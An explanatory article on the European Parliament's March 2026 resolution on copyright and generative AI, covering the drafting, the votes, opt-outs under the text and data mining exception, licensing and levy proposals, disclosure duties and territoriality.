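# The European Parliament's 2026 report on copyright and generative AI

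## What is the report, and how did Parliament adopt it?

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. Generative AI produces text, images, music, video or code after training on very large collections of existing material, including copyrighted works. In the resolution, Parliament asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to work out how AI developers should license and pay for these works, what they should disclose about them, how authors and publishers can refuse their use, and what legal status the output should have. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the rapporteur, meaning he drafted the text for the Committee on Legal Affairs and negotiated it with the other political groups.

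The resolution has no binding force. It began as an own-initiative report, which a parliamentary committee writes without a Commission proposal in front of it, and which becomes a resolution once the full Parliament (the plenary) adopts it. Under the EU treaties only the Commission may propose legislation, apart from a few exceptions that do not matter here. Parliament can amend, approve or reject a copyright law that the Commission puts forward, but it cannot start one. A resolution of this kind is therefore a request, and the Commission may decline it. COMMUNIA, in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright*, pointed out that such reports do not oblige the Commission to propose a law or to take any other particular step. (COMMUNIA is an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights; "INI" is Parliament's code for the procedure.)

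Parliament can make a stronger request under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but it did not do so here. Under that article, a majority of all its members, present or not, can formally request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), opens with a list of treaty articles that does not include Article 225. The Commission's written reply is titled *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The 460 votes in favour would have met the Article 225 threshold of about 360, so the use of the weaker form is little indication of how much support the text had.

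The resolution's practical importance comes largely from its timing. The EU's main recent copyright law, passed in 2019, is due for a mandatory evaluation from June 2026, and Electron Libre's *AI and copyright* describes the resolution as political guidance for the Commission ahead of that review.

### The law behind the dispute

Copyright in the EU arises automatically, without registration. It gives authors, performers, producers, publishers and broadcasters (together called "rights holders" in EU texts) control over copying. Training an AI model involves a lot of copying. A program called a crawler visits and downloads web pages, then the developer stores them in a dataset, filters them and trains the model on the result. Each copy needs the rights holder's permission unless a legal exception applies.

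The exceptions are in Articles 3 and 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the Copyright Directive), which every member state had to write into its national law. Both cover text and data mining. *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2025) quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information.

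Article 3 allows research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, to copy works they have lawful access to in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of this, and a contract clause that forbids it has no effect.

Article 4 is much wider. It lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works without payment to mine them for any purpose, including commercial ones, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), however, the exception does not apply to a work if the rights holder has expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means in a machine-readable form. People usually call such a reservation an opt-out.

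EU legislators agreed on these rules more than three years before ChatGPT, and whether "mining" includes training a generative model has been disputed ever since. Voss wrote in his draft that Article 4 was "neither drafted nor intended" to regulate AI training. COMMUNIA holds that Article 4 does cover training. Parliament eventually settled for a sentence about "ambiguities".

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, supports COMMUNIA's reading. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must, in particular, find and respect opt-outs made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. That duty would make little sense if training had nothing to do with Article 4. Under Article 53(1)(d), the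 provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The Commission published a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025.

Two of the AI Act's recitals also matter. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. According to recital 105, a provider that wants to mine works whose owners have opted out needs the owners' authorisation. According to recital 106, every provider that places a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy, wherever the training took place. Parliament relies heavily on this second point in the resolution, though it is in tension with territoriality, the principle that a country's copyright law governs only acts done on its territory.

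The last of these is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act until formal technical standards exist. In the copyright chapter, signatories agree, among other things, to crawl only material they can lawfully access, to obey robots.txt (a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone), and to give rights holders somewhere to complain. Companies that do not sign still have the duties in Article 53 and must show in some other way that they meet them. In the committee's version of the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), MEPs remark that not all providers have signed the code, particularly its copyright chapter.

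Suppose a regional newspaper has a free news site and a subscriber-only archive, and a company wants to train a commercial language model.

Suppose first that the newspaper has done nothing. If training counts as mining, the company may copy every article on the free site without asking or paying. It may not break into the archive, because it has no lawful access, and it may not fetch the archived articles from a pirate site. Article 4 also doesn't help the company if its chatbot later gives users whole articles, since the exception covers copying and extraction but not communicating a work to the public.

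If the newspaper adds an opt-out that crawlers can read, the company must negotiate a licence or not copy the free site. The AI Act also requires the company to have a policy for detecting such opt-outs. A university laboratory with lawful access can keep copying for scientific research, because Article 3 has no opt-out.

Even in this simple case, an opt-out on the newspaper's own site may not cover articles that a partner site has republished, and a crawler may have collected pages before the newspaper opted out. The editor also cannot easily check whether the company complied. MEPs had such problems in mind when they wrote that existing opt-out systems are "often impractical" and lack transparency.

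### Voss and the people he heard

Voss was Parliament's rapporteur for the 2019 Copyright Directive, which contains these provisions. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, said of his 2025 draft that he was returning somewhat reluctantly to an opt-out system he had helped create, and it repeated the remark on the day of the plenary vote in *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). At a press conference after the vote, Voss said he was motivated by "the development of technologies and the imbalance in rights", as quoted in Cineuropa's *The European Parliament sends a clear message*.

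He set out his own views at more length in the explanatory statement, which he wrote as rapporteur and which Parliament prints after the committee's text. He argues that Article 4 was not drafted to permit the mass use of protected works by generative AI, especially where the result is a competing product. He would also like a general EU copyright regulation, modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation, so that legislators do not have to defend copyright against a new technology every five or six years. MEPs do not vote on the explanatory statement, and it is not part of the resolution.

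This matters more than usual here because Voss left the statement almost unchanged from June 2025, while the text in front of it changed a great deal. The statement still contains a call for an immediate flat-rate fee on AI companies, but in the resolution itself Parliament opposes any scheme in which a flat-rate payment buys a global training licence. Anyone quoting "the Voss report" therefore needs to check which of the two they are quoting.

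An annex to the report contains Voss's declaration of the organisations that gave him input, which has well over a hundred entries. Those from the creative side include the German music collecting society GEMA, the record industry federation IFPI, Universal Music Group, the European Writers' Council, the Federation of European Publishers, Axel Springer and Getty Images. The technology companies include Meta, Amazon, Apple, TikTok, Anthropic, Midjourney and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Voss also lists Wikimedia France and, less predictably, the toy industry, the European shipowners and the Premier League. Organisations from music, film, broadcasting and the press clearly outnumber AI developers. This is evidence of who sought contact with Voss, but it is poor evidence of who persuaded him, because he doesn't record dates, subjects or what anyone asked for.

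The list's details are also unreliable. Microsoft and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, appear in the draft's annex but not in the final one. This is most likely a copying error, because the missing names are consecutive in the draft, between two entries for the same organisation, IFRRO, and a later part of the final list appears twice. Google is missing from the English version but appears in the German one (European Parliament, 2026).

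### From draft to resolution

Voss's draft, dated 27 June 2025, had 14 numbered paragraphs and made blunter demands than Parliament eventually did. For instance, he wanted the Commission to impose an immediate payment obligation on AI providers.

The other members of the committee proposed 370 amendments, which the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2025), dated 16 September, lists over 193 pages. Many of them contradict each other. To avoid voting on so many changes separately, the rapporteur usually works with the "shadows", the members who follow the file for the other political groups, to draft compromise amendments that each replace several of the originals.

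Voss had put forward four batches of compromises by 9 December, the date of COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the current state of the INI on Copyright* (2025). COMMUNIA reported that an earlier round had deleted the disputed passages on Article 4, but that the negotiators could not agree to leave them out. The consolidated final version, the European Parliament's *Compromise amendment proposals* (2026), followed on 19 January. In it, Voss proposed that the compromises become the whole report and that all remaining amendments fall.

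The negotiators noted in brackets which amendments a phrase came from, so readers can trace how the text changed. In paragraph 6 of the draft, Voss supported clarifying the "main flaws and ambiguities" of the mining exception, including what counts as lawful access. The negotiators kept only the reference to ambiguities, based on amendments 280 and 281, and the shortened sentence is now paragraph 1 of the resolution's operative part. The text eventually grew to 29 paragraphs.

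The committee voted on Wednesday 28 January 2026. It endorsed all the compromises, according to COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026), posted the same day, and then approved the report by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. In the European Parliament's press release, *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*, Voss said that "Generative AI must not operate outside the rule of law". His group repeated the sentence six weeks later, on the day of the plenary vote, in the EPP Group's *Clear rules for AI training on creative works* (2026).

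The committee voted on 28 January, according to the adoption record at the back of its published English report and the news agency Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI*. Some accounts give the wrong date. For example, *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives 25 February, which is the date at the head of the committee's report.

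The plenary adopted the text on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. COMMUNIA states that nobody tabled further amendments after the committee stage and that the resolution is identical to the committee's version. HowTheyVote.eu's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), however, reports votes on amendments. Both may be right, because MEPs can ask for separate votes on parts of a text, and these votes don't change the text if every part passes. The European Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, also follows the committee's wording closely, which supports COMMUNIA's account.

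Both roll calls are public. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Political group | Committee, 28 January | Plenary, 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 6 – 1 – 0 | 151 – 9 – 3 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 5 – 0 – 0 | 119 – 3 – 0 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 3 – 0 – 0 | 62 – 1 – 4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 1 – 0 – 0 | 40 – 0 – 7 |
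| The Left | 1 – 0 – 0 | 34 – 0 – 4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (national-conservative) | 1 – 0 – 0 | 33 – 25 – 15 |
| Patriots for Europe (hard right) | 0 – 1 – 2 | 1 – 17 – 46 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 – 1 – 0 | 2 – 16 – 4 |
| Non-attached members | none voting | 18 – 0 – 5 |
| Total | 17 – 3 – 2 | 460 – 71 – 88 |

Three members voted against the report in committee. The only surprise was Henrik Dahl, a Danish member of Voss's own group. The others were Mary Khan of Europe of Sovereign Nations and Ton Diepeveen of the Patriots.

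The plenary vote split in much the same way. The three groups to the right of the EPP cast 58 of the 71 votes against and 65 of the 88 abstentions. The Patriots mostly abstained, while the Conservatives divided between voting for, voting against and abstaining, with the largest share in favour. Only three members from the Socialists and the groups to their left voted against the text.

National delegations differed more sharply than the overall result suggests. Polish members split 21 to 20, with 3 abstentions, and Swedish members split 12 to 7. No French member voted against, but 25 of the 65 who took part abstained. In the Italian delegation, 64 of 72 voted in favour. These totals do not show whether opponents thought the text was too hard on AI developers, too soft on them, or not a matter for the EU.

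## Is the opt-out from AI training enough, and should AI developers pay?

Whether AI developers owe rights holders anything for training depends largely on whether Article 4 covers training. If it does not, commercial training in the EU requires permission for every protected work. Voss writes in his explanatory statement that developers have trained without this permission since at least late 2022.

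### Does Article 4 cover AI training?

Voss denied in his draft that Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. He proposed either creating a separate exception for generative AI or widening Article 4 to mention training expressly. Under both options, rights holders could opt out through a standardised, machine-readable mechanism.

Paul Keller, in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), objected that Voss rejects Article 4 but proposes an exception with the same two conditions, that access is lawful and that the rightsholder has not opted out. Keller also thinks the directive's existing definition of text and data mining fits AI training. It says the information that mining produces "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations", which is a fair description of what a model extracts from its training data. According to Keller, the British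 government also set out to improve on the EU's approach and ended up returning to it.

Keller is right about the structure, but the two approaches treat past training differently. A new exception would normally apply only from its adoption, so earlier training would remain copying without permission, and Voss raises the question of retroactive compensation. On Keller's reading, developers owe no compensation for earlier training if they had lawful access and respected opt-outs.

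MEPs replaced both the denial and the proposed exception with the sentence about "ambiguities", and recommended swift clarification. In paragraph 2 of the resolution, Parliament also calls current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and asks for an additional legal framework.

The resolution does not state that the mining exceptions apply to AI training, although COMMUNIA wrote after the plenary vote that Parliament now recognises this. Recital M lists the lawfulness of using protected works in training datasets among the key legal questions, and recital U states that the legal conditions for training need clarification. COMMUNIA had been more cautious before the committee vote, when it described the compromise as a retreat to alleged ambiguities and said it would have preferred the passages deleted.

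Other parts of the text support COMMUNIA. In recital L, MEPs accuse AI companies of ignoring rights holders' "text and data mining rights reservations", an accusation that makes most sense if those reservations have legal effect for training. Parliament also asks for better opt-out tools, which implies that developers may use works whose owners have not opted out. But Parliament recalls in paragraph 3 that every exception must pass the three-step test. This rule of international and EU law allows exceptions only in special cases, where they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. Anyone who believes that AI training fails this test can cite paragraph 3. The safest reading is that Parliament withdrew Voss's denial without adopting the opposite view.

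### The study that the committee commissioned

Lucchi, the academic whom the Legal Affairs Committee asked for advice, agrees with Voss. In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi (2025) argues that Article 4 permits the extraction of information from works, whereas copyright protects their expression, the form an author gives to ideas. Generative models encode style and structure as well as facts and can produce new text or images in the same manner, so Lucchi argues that training goes beyond mining. Lucchi adds that most generative AI training would fail the three-step test.

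Lucchi also objects to opt-outs in principle, because they treat silence as consent. The study compares this to assuming that anyone may copy a book unless the author has printed "no copying" on every page. One practical objection is that an opt-out is lost when someone reposts a work, strips its metadata or takes a screenshot of it. Another is "data laundering", in which a commercial developer obtains a dataset that a research organisation compiled under Article 3, where opt-outs have no effect.

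The distinction between information and expression is the weakest part of this argument. Copyright does not protect style as such, and the directive's definition of mining does not exclude expressive works. Lucchi recommends that EU legislators state expressly that Article 4 does not extend to generative AI training, which suggests that the current text is unclear. The practical objections hold even if Article 4 covers training.

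For the short term, Lucchi recommends an opt-in system, in which developers need permission before they train on a work. Licensing billions of works one by one is unworkable in the long run, so the study proposes a new exception that would allow training without individual permission in return for a payment that authors cannot sign away. Collective management organisations, which already collect royalties for many rights holders in music, film and the visual arts, would collect and distribute the money.

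Since nobody can trace the contribution of each work, Lucchi suggests dividing the money by each source's share of the training data, with higher weights for categories such as journalism and professional photography. For example, using invented weights, if journalism made up 10% of a dataset and had a weight of 3, while everything else had a weight of 1, journalism would receive 25% of the money (0.3 out of a weighted total of 1.2). Someone would have to set and justify the weights, and every sector would have a financial interest in the result.

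Parliament lists the study among the documents behind its resolution but adopted neither stage of the proposal. It kept the opt-out for training. Paragraph 19 says rights holders must remain free to decide whether to license their works and at what price, which is incompatible with an exception that replaces permission with a payment.

### How opt-outs work in practice

Technology companies defend the present system on the ground that it works. On the day of the plenary vote, CCIA Europe's *AI & Copyright* (2026) described the opt-out as a right that rights holders "actively exercise today". (CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association.)

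The best evidence on how many sites opt out is Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). In October 2026, Lawenda checked the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, whose web archive is a main source of training data. Among the 3.4 million sites that responded, the share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Many of these opt-outs are a platform's default setting rather than the site owner's decision. The e-commerce platform Shoptet adds an opt-out from AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they change a setting. This template accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones, and without it the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites have one. The law does not settle whether a platform's default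 counts as the rights holder's own reservation. If courts decide that it does not, most Czech opt-outs will have no legal effect.

These figures have limits. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so lists based on its archive leave out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of the listed ones. Websites are also a poor proxy for rights holders, since many are shops. Popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and 31% of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular opt out. CCIA Europe's claim therefore holds reasonably well for large, professionally run sites but poorly for small ones. Lawenda's data do not show whether the owners of small sites are content with AI training, unaware that they can opt out, or afraid that opting out would lose them visitors.

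A site that blocks a multi-purpose crawler to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that robots.txt cannot separate training from search indexing, and that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes.

Robots.txt rules usually name individual crawlers, and many site owners name only some. Among the sites that opt out this way, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) block only one company's crawlers, according to Lawenda, which leaves their pages open to the others. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The legal requirements also differ between countries. Polish law requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while the Slovak provision prescribes no form.

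The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite earlier research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the file as written. Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested four increasingly strict versions on their own institution's website and found that scrapers complied selectively. Both results can be true, because many scrapers do not belong to the big AI companies. In recital L, MEPs refer to "evidence of the widespread violation of copyright rules" without citing any. The research on the four large operators does not support this claim with respect to robots.txt, but it does not cover pirated copies or datasets bought from others.

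### The EUIPO list

To address these problems, Voss proposed a central register at the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the EU agency that registers trade marks and designs. Under the draft, rights holders would record their opt-outs and licence offers there, and EUIPO would mediate licences where necessary. In the explanatory statement, he describes this as a possible one-stop shop for AI developers. He also accepts the drawback that only works with an opt-out or an entry in the register would be protected from this kind of use.

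Parliament's version is more tentative. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, Parliament asks the Commission to assess whether tools that use a limited number of machine-readable formats to exclude works from training are necessary and feasible. It proposes that EUIPO manage and list the exclusions and refer to existing catalogues. Taking part should be simple and cheap, and a new mechanism must not override earlier refusals. EUIPO's role in licensing shrank from mediation to support for a voluntary process in each sector.

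Robots.txt applies to a web address, and the site's owner often does not hold the rights to everything on it. A register could solve this problem, because a photographer whose picture appears on 50 news sites controls none of their robots.txt files but could register the picture once. This helps only if a developer can recognise the picture when its crawler finds a cropped copy without metadata. Lucchi writes that no current tagging system can reliably track duplicates, so a list of names and titles alone would achieve little. Parliament leaves the register's technical design open.

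### From a duty to pay to voluntary licences

The opt-out also determines how much bargaining power rights holders have. Developers have little reason to pay for works they may lawfully copy for free. If Article 4 covers training, the market for licences therefore consists mainly of works that are opted out or behind a paywall.

Voss wanted to bypass this problem with an immediate payment obligation in his draft, which was to apply until the reforms took effect. The negotiators replaced it with a request in paragraph 21 of the resolution that the Commission examine whether there is "a possible solution" for paying for past uses where no licensing market could yet develop. The same sentence still refers to "such an obligation" applying until the reforms, evidently a remnant of the draft, although it no longer contains any obligation. COMMUNIA counted the removal of immediate mandatory payment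 among the improvements.

For future uses, Parliament "encourages" AI providers to seek voluntary licences and asks the Commission to help set up collective agreements for each sector, where appropriate. A developer would then negotiate once with an organisation that represents, say, thousands of composers, and the organisation would pass the money on to them. Individual creators and small companies must have access to these agreements, and anyone may still refuse or negotiate alone.

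Parliament wants creators to receive fair payment, but it does not call for a general duty on developers to buy licences for training. Press coverage made its position sound stronger. The Brussels Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament* (2026) reported that Parliament wanted the EU to ensure that companies "will have to pay", and Association Executives' *Federation of European Publishers Responds to Parliament's AI Copyright Vote* (2026) described the text as a call for stronger licensing obligations on developers.

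Creators' organisations welcomed the vote, but their interests in licensing differ. GESAC represents 32 European authors' societies, which license works collectively. Its general manager, Adriana Moscoso del Prado, said in *Plenary vote* (2026) that authors' societies "must play a central role" in a licensing market. *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), by the music authors' society Sacem, goes further and credits Parliament with recognising that collective management provides an efficient and balanced framework for AI licensing. Parliament uses almost the same words in paragraph 9, but about voluntary agreements "where appropriate", and paragraph 19 treats individual and collective licences equally. A songwriter is unlikely to get a meeting with an AI company and so needs a society. A large news publisher or image bank can make its own deal, as several have done with OpenAI, and may not want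 to be paid the same price as smaller competitors.

Voss expects that AI companies will not need every publisher or every work, so rights holders without bargaining power may get nothing if they ask for money. He thinks only flat-rate fees or stronger collective organisation would probably help them.

CCIA Europe similarly warns that requiring prior authorisation or broad licensing would act as a "compliance tax" on companies in many sectors, and that start-ups unable to negotiate complex licences with major publishers "would be priced out of the market". It wants the EU to enforce existing law instead of adding to it.

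The objection applies only partly to what Parliament adopted. Parliament kept the opt-out for training but demands express consent when AI systems use news content for other purposes, such as answering a user's question from a newspaper's articles. On start-ups, Lucchi replies that collective licences avoid individual negotiations, and that lighter duties could apply to non-profit and open-source projects. Lucchi also cites OpenAI's agreements with publishers as evidence that licensing is feasible, but they show only that a very well-funded company can afford it, which CCIA Europe does not dispute. The dispute depends on what a collective licence would cost a company with 20 employees, and nobody in this exchange offers an estimate.

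### The fee of 5 to 7%

In the explanatory statement, Voss calls for AI companies to pay a flat fee of 5 to 7% of their global turnover until legislators find a lasting solution. This is the only concrete price in the debate. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay €500 million to €700 million a year. Voss does not explain how he arrived at the percentages.

He also leaves open most of what a company would need to know to calculate its bill:

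- whether the fee falls on the company that trains a model, the company that sells a service built on it, or both;
- whether it applies to all turnover or only to turnover from generative AI;
- who receives the money, and how they divide it;
- whether a developer may deduct what it already pays for licences;
- whether payment makes the training lawful, including for works with an opt-out.

Keller asked whose revenue counts and from which activities. For a company that earns €100 billion, of which €10 billion comes from generative AI, the annual fee is €500 million to €700 million if only the generative AI revenue counts and €5 billion to €7 billion if all of it does. It is also unclear why European rights holders should receive a percentage of worldwide turnover when the training data come from all over the world.

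Parliament opposes a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. That does not strictly rule out Voss's fee, which he presents as compensation and not as a licence. But in the same paragraph, Parliament says that rights holders and AI providers should negotiate the value of protected content in good faith, and Voss's fee would leave them nothing to negotiate because it is a fixed percentage of turnover.

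### A levy on AI services instead

Keller agrees with Voss that AI companies should pay, but thinks copyright licensing is the wrong way to collect the money. He expects payments for individual acts of copying to bring meaningful sums only to the largest rights holders, and to leave out people who contribute to public knowledge without seeking payment, such as those who work on commons-based projects.

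Open Future therefore proposes a levy on the revenue of AI services whose models were trained on publicly available information. A company would owe the levy when it puts a service on the market, rather than when it copies a work. Revenue is easier to observe than training, and the country where the training took place would matter less. Developers would also not need to list every work they used, because the levy is based on the assumption that they used public material. Open Future has not settled the rate or how to distribute the proceeds, so its proposal shares some of the gaps that Keller criticises in Voss's.

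Lucchi considers a flat levy easy to collect, but objects that it is not linked to actual use and may conflict with international trade rules on intellectual property. Many rights holders would have the more basic objection that a levy pays them without letting them refuse the use of their work.

Parliament insists on negotiated prices, which leaves little room for a levy. But it added a phrase to Voss's text that is close to Keller's concern, asking in paragraph 17 for payment mechanisms that also serve "the sustainability of the public information ecosystem". In paragraph 15, it names online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives among the resources whose future the Commission should examine.

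## What would developers have to disclose, and what does the report say about AI outputs?

To negotiate a licence, a rights holder needs some idea of what a developer has copied. At present most rights holders cannot find out.

The public summary that the AI Act requires describes the sources of training data rather than individual works. According to the European Commission, a developer must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, or fewer if it is a small company. A small site may therefore not be on the list. A photographer can learn that a crawler visited a large image site, but not whether it took a particular picture.

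Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, examined 40 laws, rulings and guidelines, mainly from the EU and the United States. None creates a general duty for developers to tell authors that their works were used for training. Kochetkov calls the EU summary the only routine source of information for rights holders, who cannot inspect the training data themselves. In his explanatory statement, Voss calls the summary "completely inadequate" because it is a summary.

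### An itemised list of works

In recital Y of the resolution, MEPs ask for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". They want similar disclosure for fine-tuning (training a model further for a narrower purpose), inference (running a model to answer queries) and retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents at the time of a query and building the answer from them). The duty would also fall on deployers, which are companies that use someone else's AI system in their own business.

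However, the list appears only in a recital, and the request in paragraph 12 is softer. Voss's draft called for "full, actionable transparency", but the negotiators deleted both adjectives and left a garbled sentence about models "placed accessing on the market in the EU". The sentence most likely means that developers should document the protected works they use and give the documentation to a trusted intermediary, such as EUIPO. Paragraph 12 also requires balancing transparency with trade secrets. But in paragraph 13, Parliament says that no legal framework for AI training should exist without "full transparency", so a publisher who wants the complete list can cite the resolution too.

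MEPs assert in recital Y that information about which third-party content a company used is not a trade secret under EU law, but CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) argues that more reporting would compromise trade secrets and threaten the security of models. Voss's answer is to use EUIPO as an intermediary. If secrecy prevents open disclosure, the developer would inform EUIPO, which would tell rights holders about the use of their own works, so competitors would not see the whole list.

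COMMUNIA considers a complete list of works "practically impossible" because training datasets are so large and varied. Copyright needs no registration, so developers have no database that shows whether a text is protected and who owns it. One web page can contain an article, three photographs and 40 readers' comments, all with different owners. It would be much easier to list the web addresses the developer copied from, and EUIPO could make that list searchable. COMMUNIA's objection is therefore strong against a list of works but weaker against a list of addresses. Parliament does not say whether a list of addresses would be enough.

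MEPs also suggest watermarks, which are hidden signals that a rights holder embeds in a file. AI companies would have to leave them intact and offer a tool that searches the training data for them. The tool would not find pictures that a crawler collected before they were watermarked.

Another difficulty is the number of records that retrieval would generate. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day and opens five pages for each would produce 50 million entries a day. In his 2025 comment for Open Future, Keller expected that reporting every retrieval to rights holders would create "noise rather than clarity". COMMUNIA adds that detailed retrieval records would raise privacy concerns.

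Parliament partly addressed this criticism. For retrieval, it asks in paragraph 12 that crawlers identify themselves to the website's operator and that AI companies keep detailed records of their crawling, but not that they send every entry to the rights holder. Keller returned to the subject in *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, published by Wolters Kluwer. He argues that the problem of naming an answer's sources can probably be solved, since publishers want payment and developers want answers that users can verify.

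Rights holders argue that their rights are worth little without disclosure. During the negotiations on the AI Act, fifteen creative organisations wrote that existing protections did not have "the slightest chance to work" without record-keeping and transparency (Agence Europe, *Fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*). Parliament agrees, and in paragraph 20 of its report calls transparency an essential prerequisite for a licensing market.

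Licensing doesn't always require an itemised list. Large publishers have signed agreements with AI companies without one, because they control archives that the companies want. CCIA Europe would leave disclosure to such contracts, but this doesn't help rightsholders with whom no company is negotiating. The argument for disclosure is much stronger in lawsuits, because the claimant has to prove copying.

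### A photographer's lawsuit

Suppose a photographer has opted out of AI training and believes that a company nevertheless trained its image generator on one of her pictures.

Under current law, she must prove that she holds the rights and that the company copied the picture. An output that resembles her picture is weak evidence of copying, because the model may have learned from other photographs of the same subject. EU law allows a court to order the company to produce evidence it holds, but only after she has presented enough reasonably available evidence to support her claim. She may well have none, because the evidence of copying is in the company's dataset.

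Voss's draft proposed an irrebuttable presumption. If an AI company had not fully met its transparency duties, the court would have to assume that it had trained on a disputed photograph, even if complete records showed that its crawler had never accessed it.

Paragraph 24 of the resolution makes the presumption rebuttable. The court still starts from the same assumption, but the company can disprove it, for example by letting an expert search the dataset. This will be hard without records, so companies have a reason to keep them. COMMUNIA called the change more proportionate and legally sounder. But Parliament also extended the presumption beyond training to inference and retrieval-augmented generation.

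The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the proposal a "game-changer for enforcement". Its effect would depend on what counts as full compliance. If the itemised list is the standard, and COMMUNIA is right that nobody can produce one, every developer will fail and the presumption will always apply. CCIA Europe considers a presumption of use technically impossible to implement and expects excessive litigation. Voss warns in the explanatory statement that legislators must weigh legal presumptions and a reversed burden of proof "very carefully", yet his draft makes the presumption irrebuttable.

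The presumption also covers only whether a work was used, and using a work is not always infringement. If the photographer had not opted out, the company could admit that it trained on her picture and rely on Article 4. The German photographer Robert Kneschke could easily show that his picture was in a dataset compiled by the non-profit LAION, because LAION publishes its datasets. The Hamburg Regional Court still ruled against him in 2024, applying the exception for scientific research.

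If the photographer wins, the company pays her reasonable and proportionate legal costs, whether she relied on the presumption or on other evidence. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights already makes the losing side bear such costs as a general rule, although a court may depart from it for reasons of fairness. *Copyright and wrong*, a lawyer's presentation, compares the costs rule to one in the Digital Services Act, under which a platform pays the user's costs if the user wins an out-of-court dispute. A user who loses such a dispute normally does not have to pay the platform's costs. Parliament offers the photographer no such protection, so she still risks having to pay a large company's lawyers if she loses.

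### Models trained outside the EU

Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI model placed on the EU market, wherever the copying took place (paragraph 16). Otherwise, a company could avoid that law by training its models elsewhere. The EU would bar a model from its market if the developer had not observed copyright. Voss's draft had raised territoriality only in its recitals and had not proposed a ban.

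Creators' organisations support the wider reach. In *European Parliament’s Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors’ rights* (2026), GESAC welcomed the call to apply EU and national copyright law to all generative AI services. CCIA Europe objects that copyright is strictly territorial under Article 5 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and that companies would face conflicting legal demands.

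In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025), a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains the legal problem with an example from another scholar, Alexander Peukert. A company does all its copying and training in Japan and then offers the model in Europe. Under EU rules on applicable law, the law that applies is that of the country for which the rights holder claims protection. For copying in Japan, that is Japanese law, which has a different exception for data mining. The mining is over by the time the model reaches Europe, so the company does not breach Article 4 by offering it there. Meta and Google supported Quintais's project, which he says he carried out independently.

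Parliament relies on recital 106 of the AI Act for the opposite conclusion. Quintais replies that a mere recital cannot override the rules of a separate area of law. Article 53 itself only requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law is territorial.

Defenders of recital 106 treat it as a condition for entering the EU market. The EU can refuse a product that fails its safety rules, even though it does not regulate how the foreign factory that made it works. They argue that it can likewise refuse a model whose developer ignored opt-outs. Quintais accepts that the AI Act follows this product-safety approach, but does not accept that the Act can extend copyright law to copying abroad.

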